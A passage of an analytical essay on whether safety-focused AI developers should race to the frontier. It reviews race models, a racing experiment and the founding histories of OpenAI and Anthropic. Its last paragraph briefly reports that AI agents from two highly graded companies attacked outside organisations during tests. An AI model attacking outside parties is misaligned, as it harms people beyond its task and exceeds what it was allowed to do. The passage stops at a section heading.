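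This is awkward for the keep-pace argument, which starts from the claim that it matters a great deal who wins. The only enmity in the rule is the second team's, so a leader with no ill will towards anybody still has to cut its precautions if its nearest rival can't bear to lose. A second-placed team that thinks the leader must be stopped can therefore do a lot of damage without ever overtaking it.

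The gap between the top two teams matters as much as the enmity. At full enmity, halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%. In an exact tie, the chance is 100% if there is any enmity at all. A close race is the most dangerous kind in this model, so a second team that keeps pace with the leader increases the risk.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skipping precautions. When it is large, skill decides the race and there is little to gain from taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues work out the average danger for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everybody's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

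| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. But additional teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

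In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up in order to win, whereas a team that knows nothing would be giving up safety for a small and uncertain gain. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so they have a much better idea of their relative positions. Keeping capabilities secret might help in principle, but "Racing to the precipice" warns that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

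### Adding a reckless team

In the model, all teams have the same chance of success at a given level of safety. The keep-pace argument concerns teams whose chances differ, so adding such teams to the model might support the argument even though the original version does not.

Suppose a reckless team, R, is half as likely to succeed as a careful team, C, when both give up the same amount of speed for safety. R has an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2. C has an enmity of 0, so it wants only to avoid a disaster and does not mind which team wins.

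If R wins with safety s, C expects success with a probability of s/2. If C overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of s − 0.2. Overtaking is better whenever s is above 0.4, so R limits its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. R's chance of success is half of that, or 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If C had stayed out, R would have had no reason to hurry and would have taken every precaution it knew, and the chance of disaster would have been 50%.

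C has raised the danger by 30 percentage points, although it meant well. Its low opinion of R's competence has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5 between two equally careful teams.

Leading the race does not necessarily help C. If C is 0.2 ahead, R's enmity forces C down to a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is again 80%. C would need a lead of more than 0.5 to do better than by leaving R alone. In general, C should stay in front only if the safety level it can choose there, Δ/e, is higher than R's chance of success without competition. This depends heavily on R's enmity. If it were 0.25, and R thought itself as careful as C, a lead of 0.2 would let C choose a safety level of 0.8. The chance of disaster would then be 20%, so C would be right to stay in front.

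The keep-pace argument is stronger when there is a third team. Suppose that C is 0.2 ahead of R, and a second reckless team, identical to R, is 0.2 behind R. If C leaves, R still has to race the other reckless team. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 80% if C stays. But if C is 0.2 behind one reckless team and 0.2 ahead of the other, the chance of disaster is 80% whether or not C stays.

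Adding reckless teams can make the argument hold, but only if the careful developer is in front and the others would keep racing without it. Several companies now work near the frontier, so the example with three teams is more realistic than the one with two. It is still doubtful whether a careful developer can get far enough ahead to use its lead for safety.

### The saviour's trap

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also finds that players who believe their system is safer than their rival's hurry to deploy it. Two players each decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains V. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Each player compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. If both systems are equally safe, the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so even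 an enormous D does not deter either player from deploying.

If the player thinks its own system is safer, the loss no longer cancels. Deploying first now has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

**premium = D × (own chance of being safe − rival's chance of being safe)**

Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and a player thinks its own system has a 91% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90% chance. The premium is then 10, so a difference of one percentage point, which nobody could measure, would lead the player to deploy even if the system were worth nothing to it. The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to rush.

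Tan calls this a trap, which is only partly fair. If the player really is safer and the rival is about to deploy, the premium benefits everyone. It becomes a trap when both players believe they are the safer one, since each then has a reason to deploy before finishing its safety work.

The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying at once if the player waits. This assumes perfect substitution, for which the coal company in the Rocky Hill case could offer no evidence. If the rival would wait too, both could do more safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The size does matter in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that is behind can win only by being less safe than the leader. The worse a disaster is compared with losing (lower "enmity" in the model), the less willing the second team is to take that risk.

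Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and giving the loser a share of the winner's gains. Sharing the gains works much like reducing enmity, because the loser then has less to fear from a rival's success.

### The unilateralist's curse

Competitors can also make harmful decisions when they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead as soon as one member's estimate is favorable, so the most optimistic member makes the decision.

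In the example, the action has a true value of −1. Nobody in the group is selfish, and their estimates of that value are correct on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five.

For AI, the action might be releasing a system that several developers can build. The developer that thinks the system is safest will tend to release it first, and will on average have underestimated the danger. If only one developer wants to go ahead, it should take that as evidence against its own judgment.

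Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the action does not depend on who takes it, which the keep-pace argument denies. But the unilateralist's curse also applies to developers' opinions of themselves. Suppose that five developers are equally safe, and that each is as likely to overrate itself as to underrate itself. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one overrates itself is 97%. The developer that overrates itself the most will feel the strongest duty to win.

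Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, but told nobody. When the war began, he feared that Germany would build such a weapon and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed and that the United States was more likely to use the bomb offensively. According to Polborn, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote after the war that fear of an uncontrollable reaction was one reason Hitler decided not to pursue a bomb.

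As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning before acting. If that is impractical, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero, but two people should each act only if theirs is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. By the same logic, a developer that thinks it is slightly safer than its rivals should probably act as if it were no safer.

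The principle also counts against letting a single party veto a decision, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does, because this leaves the decision to the most pessimistic party.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if others would not, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong expects the curse to do the most harm where such safeguards are missing, which he associates with rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three descriptions.

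*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more bluntly that the historical record does not support a general rule against acting alone, and argues that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The record is a good reason not to apply the principle to every dissident and inventor, but it is weaker evidence about actions that could cause a global catastrophe, because humanity survived every mistake in it.

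### Is it worse to have many rivals?

In Polborn's own model, each developer chooses how powerful to make its system. A system that exceeds some unknown limit causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends on whichever developer builds the most powerful system, as in the weakest-link games. A more powerful system also improves its developer's chance of winning.

In this model, a developer that is more restrained than the others can loosen its restrictions without adding any danger, because another developer is already closer to the limit. All developers therefore adopt the same level of restraint, which is set by the one that most wants to win. A careful developer that keeps pace improves its own chance of winning but makes nobody safer, because it ends up behaving exactly like its most reckless rival.

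The resulting danger can be large even if winning is worth little. Suppose that winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, that the risk rises linearly with power, and that a slight technical advantage nearly always decides the contest. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single developer would take no risk. Two is the worst number because a small advantage is most likely to be decisive against one opponent. This holds as long as no developer values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

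*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, each firm spends a larger proportion on speed, and the race becomes more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off, on average, if anybody succeeds. Dropping out would not protect them, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would still harm them.

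These models therefore don't settle whether five developers are more dangerous than two, though in all of them two are more dangerous than one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris (2026)). Leakage would then be negative, the opposite of what the substitution argument implies. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private firms, though the paper's abstract says only that cautious public entry helps in some environments.

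This is probably the race models' best support for a careful developer joining the race. But it depends on rivals believing that the newcomer will be slow, so a developer that promises to match its competitors' speed gives them no such reason to relax.

### Rivals that can wait

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends in a single step. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge improves at random moments until, at the third level, it can use the technology without risk. Before then, it can deploy a powerful but dangerous version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or hold off. While the leading state holds off, the other may catch up. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e.

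In this model, too, higher enmity never makes the race safer. The effect of a closer race depends on enmity and on the laggard's chance of winning with what it has. If enmity is moderate or that chance is small, the laggard waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If enmity is high and the chance is fair, the laggard gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is some way behind and can win only by cutting a corner. As the laggard catches up, it becomes more cautious, because it can hope to win with something safer.

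The leader sometimes responds by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. It is then following the keep-pace argument, and it can be right to do so, but it is still taking a risk that neither state would take if each could trust the other to wait.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard may hold off, which lowers the total danger. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 18% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A careful developer that hopes to help by sharing its safety methods would have to consider this risk, although it disappears once the technology is safe enough.

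A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, describes a bargain that can sometimes prevent the race. The laggard gives up the dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the deal out of self-interest, so no outside authority has to enforce it.

### An AI race in the laboratory

These models assume that competitors calculate their best move. In evolutionary game theory, players instead copy strategies that seem to be doing well. Since 2020, The Anh Han and various co-authors have studied AI races this way. Fernández Domingos and Han tested such a model on real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

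They recruited participants online and paired them up, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got half each. But the winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

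Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each in a game of average length. Each is tempted to choose Unsafe, because doing so once is enough to beat an opponent who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum setback risk of 60%, that one choice carries a risk of only about 7%.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. People who took bigger gambles in a separate test were also no more likely to choose Unsafe. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was significant in a simple comparison of groups, but not after the researchers accounted for how each game had developed.

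Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players whose own last choice was Safe, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 80–90%. This was the clearest pattern, though it was found by searching through the data afterwards.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). In an analysis that left out first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose it again.

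The evolutionary model has four strategies. Two of them, always Safe and always Unsafe, never change. The other two copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favor whatever earns the most, the most successful strategy is always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when players almost ignore earnings. If a simulated player meets someone who earns 10 units more, the probability of copying that person is 52.5%, barely above chance. The fit is therefore rather weak evidence that competitive incentives explain what people did.

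The follow-up *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) runs the same game with AI language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. It reports that leading models behave more extremely than people, whose choices vary more.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the keep-pace argument. The setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Nobody had to decide whether to beat a rival known to be careless, and the stakes were a few pounds. The results do cast some doubt on the idea that competitors are careful or reckless by nature. Participants' taste for gambling did not predict their choices, and their first choice only weakly predicted later ones. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If AI developers respond to each other in the same way, they would become somewhat more cautious when a rival is cautious and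 hastier when a rival rushes. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they did not establish cause and effect, because each move depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game.

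## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded so that a careful developer would lead

Unlike the players in that experiment, who knew nothing about the people they were racing, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought they knew their main rivals quite well. Distrust of those rivals was a large part of why they started each company. Philosophers had argued about this kind of reasoning decades earlier, using a case about a chemist.

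### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams described the chemist in 1973, in an essay against utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reprints the case. The chemist, George, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife's job is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. He is offering George the post partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

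A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right. Utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also treats his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference to weigh against everybody else's. Williams thought people have commitments that matter to them in a different way from such preferences. In Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), the lecturer gives the example of looking after his own son, although other children are needier. A person who has to drop such commitments whenever other people's plans mean that keeping them would lead to a worse outcome loses what Williams called integrity. Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller can save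 nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that the traveller should shoot.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He too gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover thought people use the excuse far too readily, partly because they ignore harms that are too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals a bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no single bandit makes a noticeable difference, but the bowls still end up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit does as much harm as before. People also forget side effects, such as the encouragement that a refusal gives to others.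 But if somebody else really would do the same thing, and there are no side effects, Glover saw little merit in refusing just to avoid doing it oneself.

Carbon emitters are roughly like the bandits who take single beans. The founders of AI companies are closer to George, since their argument depends on who would take their place. But George's case is better than theirs in two respects. First, the laboratory has one vacancy, so by filling it he keeps the keener man out. OpenAI's founders opened a second laboratory instead of taking a post at Google that would have gone to somebody more reckless. Second, George does good by working slowly. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals, so any good it does has to come from how it builds its systems or from its influence on others.

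### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. It would therefore be good, he wrote, for "someone other than Google to do it first". The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he had in mind a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees.

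Altman first assumed that AI would be developed whatever he did, which amounts to assuming 100% leakage. He gave no evidence for this, just as the coal company gave none at Rocky Hill. He then claimed that Google was the wrong company to build it, but did not explain why in the email.

The founders gave their reasons in other emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They worried mostly about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in early 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress, and that it would be very bad if the lab won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create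 an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.

These complaints are more about power than carelessness. DeepMind's founders could hardly be accused of ignoring the dangers. Co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Hassabis has spoken of pausing when superintelligence is near so that scientists can study the systems closely. Musk and the others disliked the thought of one company, or one man, being in charge. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is a case of high enmity. A leader chased by a team that expects dictatorship if it loses has to give up most of its precautions, however conscientious either team is.

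Brockman and Sutskever made the point about dictatorship while objecting to Musk's demand for control of OpenAI, which they feared would let him become the dictator instead. Musk left the board in 2018 after a power struggle, according to Fortune (2023). In 2023 he complained that he had meant OpenAI to be an open, nonprofit "counterweight to Google", and that it had become a closed, profit-maximizing company effectively controlled by Microsoft. By November of that year he had a competing chatbot.

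The original plan was more ambitious than "counterweight" suggests. In June 2015 Altman proposed that the mission should be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything. The Decoder reports that Altman also suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until it could appear alongside news of the laboratory. Deciding to build AI gives someone a new reason to time, and perhaps to soften, a call for limits on it, which is the kind of side effect that Glover thought people overlook.

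### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI seems to have understood the danger of starting a race. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

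This pledge depends on who the rival is, a condition that makes sense for AI but that a climate pledge doesn't need. Suppose two developers each have a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and racing adds ten percentage points to both. The danger is 15% while they compete, and 5% if one drops out and the other slows down. The rival can be less careful than the developer who stops. If the two are equally likely to win, dropping out lowers the danger as long as the rival's risk without a race is below 25%, five times that of the developer who stops. These figures assume that no third company is racing too. If one is, the promise to assist matters more than the promise to stop, since the extra people and computers help the leader stay ahead.

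But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. The Charter names no outside judge and gives no test for whether a rival is value-aligned or safety-conscious. A developer that has raised billions of dollars and believes in its own work will find it hard to conclude that a competitor deserves to win. The unilateralist's curse suggests that the developer that most overestimates its own safety is the least likely to step aside.

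The promise also covers only some of the situations in which it would help. It applies when a rival gets close to AGI "before we do", so two companies that are equally close can both keep racing, although a tie is the most dangerous position in the race model. Precautions slow developers down in that model, so a safety-conscious rival is also less likely than a reckless one to be ahead. The Charter's next section commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it considers policy work and safety advocacy alone insufficient. If OpenAI succeeds, it will seldom be behind a rival, and the promise will seldom apply.

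OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It probably came closest to joining forces with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and briefly spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies under his leadership. The idea infuriated many OpenAI employees, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. A former executive has since testified that the board considered it "extremely briefly", and Altman was back within days. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, so the Charter did not require a merger, but the employees' reaction suggests how they might respond if it ever did.

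It would be easier today to argue that some project is close to AGI, but OpenAI now seems less likely to describe its main rival, Anthropic, as value-aligned. Altman has called Anthropic's advertisements deceptive, and Amodei has accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. At a summit in India in February 2026, the two men stood next to each other and refused to join hands when the prime minister asked everyone on stage to do so.

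It is unclear whether the promise still holds. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that leaves the promise out. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the company has not published a withdrawal. Altman promises in the new statement to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but he does not mention this change. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

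Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This sounds more like a joint pause than like one company making way for another. A joint pause may well be more useful, because nobody has to agree on which company is the careful one, but Altman's expectation doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

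### Anthropic and the race to the top

Amodei, one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT, was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left in late 2020. He and several colleagues who left with him founded Anthropic in 2021. Karen Hao (2026), in a Toyo Keizai article on OpenAI's infighting, attributes the departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI.

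Anthropic set out its reasons in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company expected AI to have an enormous impact, possibly within a decade, and said nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In that case, researchers who never work with such models would be studying the wrong thing. Anthropic acknowledged that building large models for safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish work that would advance capabilities.

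This argument differs from Altman's. It would hold even if every other developer were careful, because it is about safety researchers needing access to the most powerful models. But they don't necessarily need to own those models. Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators and promised them access similar to its employees'. If other companies did the same, independent researchers could study the most powerful models without anyone founding another company. They still could not do the safety research that requires deciding how those models are trained.

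Anthropic makes the substitution argument more directly in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and values it wants its AI model to have. It calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is very similar to Altman's email, except that it doesn't mention Google. Anthropic adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that it still takes full responsibility for its own actions. This partly answers Williams's complaint, because Anthropic does not claim that its rivals' behaviour excuses its own.

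In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives a third reason, which he calls the race to the top. He claims that the risk from AI depends on how people build it and how societies govern it. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt. It can also attract good researchers through responsible practices, so that competitors have to match those practices to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

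Amodei denies that any of this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In the race to the top, a careful developer reduces the danger by changing what its rivals do, so it could succeed even if it lost, whereas in the best-shot version of the keep-pace argument it has to finish first. In the earlier example, where racing added ten points to both developers' risks, the total was 23% whether careful C raced or paused. If reckless R copies enough of C's practices to bring its own risk down from 35% to 30%, the total falls to 21%, and C is right to keep racing.

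But if C's efforts to stay in front add just two more points to both companies' risks, the total returns to 23% and the benefit is lost. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If a company in second or third place can raise its rivals' standards, then the race to the top is a stronger reason to be a serious competitor than to be the leader.

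He also still wants to get there first. In the same essay, he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do. He now wants to outrun those states and hopes to influence other companies.

### Did the careful newcomers speed things up?

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. A year later Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. All these founders had spoken about the dangers of AI, and each company they started added a competitor. In models of AI races, adding teams usually increases the danger, although in some it reduces it.

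The blogger Scott Alexander made this charge in a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans for AGI. People worried about AI had hoped that DeepMind, as the only leading company, could take its time, and he thought the founding of OpenAI had ended that hope. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that her colleagues in AI safety were too quick to treat a race as inevitable. She reasoned that winning is worth little if the technology is likely to kill everyone, and that societies have held back other technologies that somebody had a reason to pursue, such as human cloning.

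The best evidence for the critics is how ChatGPT came to be released. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes how some employees argued against releasing it, because other laboratories would then rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Amodei was worried enough to hold Claude back. OpenAI was building similar tools and at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 it heard rumours of Anthropic's project. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026), citing four people, reports that Altman immediately told his staff to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

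Anthropic had done what a careful developer should do, but rumours of its chatbot were enough to set off the rush it wanted to avoid. Holding back still delayed the rush by about five months, assuming that a release in, say, July would have started it at once. Without the rumours, the delay might have been eight months. By this rough estimate, OpenAI's reaction cancelled a little over a third of the possible delay. That is above the usual estimates for carbon leakage but well below the 100% that Altman assumed in 2015. Two years after Anthropic held back its chatbot, Amodei told a reporter from *Time* that he suspected waiting had been right.

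The same events look worse for Anthropic when compared with a world in which it never existed. There would have been no Anthropic chatbot to hold back and no rumour, so OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 or longer to release its own. In that case, critics can blame Anthropic for an acceleration of at least three months, which may understate the effect because ChatGPT influenced the industry so much. But OpenAI was going to release something anyway, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole boom to Anthropic.

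The two companies have kept pushing each other to move faster. In late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after he saw OpenAI's early success with such models. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. The head of Arena, a company that compares AI models, told Reuters that when either releases something, he expects the other to follow soon. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blames the split between them for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

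Selling shares has probably made it harder for Anthropic to hold back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, concludes from the company's prospectus that the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also takes the document to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. Amodei replies to such criticism that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz grants that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

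*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Just before the share sale, winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes signed a statement saying that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories also included a founder of a movement that wants AI to develop faster, who uses the name Beff Jezos online. The signatories presumably did not all object to the same thing, so the statement is poor evidence that Anthropic has sped up the race. But it does show how little even experts agree on whether Anthropic is the careful developer its founders meant it to be.

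### What rivals copied

Defenders of Anthropic can point to practices that spread. The usual example is its 2023 safety policy, which linked stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. In 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. More recently, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

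Anthropic's example probably contributed to this, but it was not the only influence. Independent researchers had helped to develop the idea of linking safeguards to capabilities. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so OpenAI would have been under some pressure to produce one even if Anthropic had never existed. The first company to publish gets the credit when others follow, even if they are all responding to the same demand.

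Amodei's evidence about recruits is more direct, since he describes how the influence works. But it is his own account, and it concerns practices that candidates know about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect is real and usually good, but he worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would mislead other companies about what matters to the people they hope to hire.

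Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the "top" may not be high enough. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, so it draws other companies into both races. This could be worthwhile if its safety practices were enough to prevent a disaster, but he thinks they are woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals that copy them face the danger sooner and still can't handle it. The disagreement is mostly about how hard AI safety is, which can't be settled by looking at who copied whom.

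### A world without OpenAI or Anthropic

Whether these companies made AI safer depends on what their founders, investors and rivals would have done otherwise. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI. They could have argued for caution there, with more influence over the leading company than they had from outside, or they could have lost the argument and kept building its models. Defenders of Anthropic tend not to mention that a company may become less careful when its careful people leave to compete with it.

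In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Investors like him might never have funded an AI company that did not promise to be safe, so some of their money probably added to the total spent on the race. The large technology companies that invested later would have spent heavily on AI anyway.

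The hardest part of the comparison is judging what Google would have done without OpenAI. In 2022, Google had capable chatbots that it had not released to the public. It might have kept them inside the company for years, or another start-up might have pushed it to release them a few months later. If Google would have waited, OpenAI's founders brought about much of the race they feared. Otherwise, Altman's claim that AI was coming anyway is much more plausible, though it still would not follow that his company was the right one to build it.

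Only a handful of companies were founded for the sake of safety, and each changed the conditions for the next. Amodei believes that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy, but that record can't show what would have happened without Anthropic. It can help answer the narrower question of whether companies that set out to be careful have been noticeably safer than their competitors.

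## How far AI developers differ in safety, on the record of 2025 and 2026

The keep-pace argument holds only if some AI developers take more care than others and their extra care makes a disaster less likely. Independent reviewers now regularly grade the companies' precautions, so the differences in care are fairly well documented. It is harder to tell whether that care prevents accidents. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from the two companies with the highest grades had attacked outside organisations during tests.

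### Grades for nine companies

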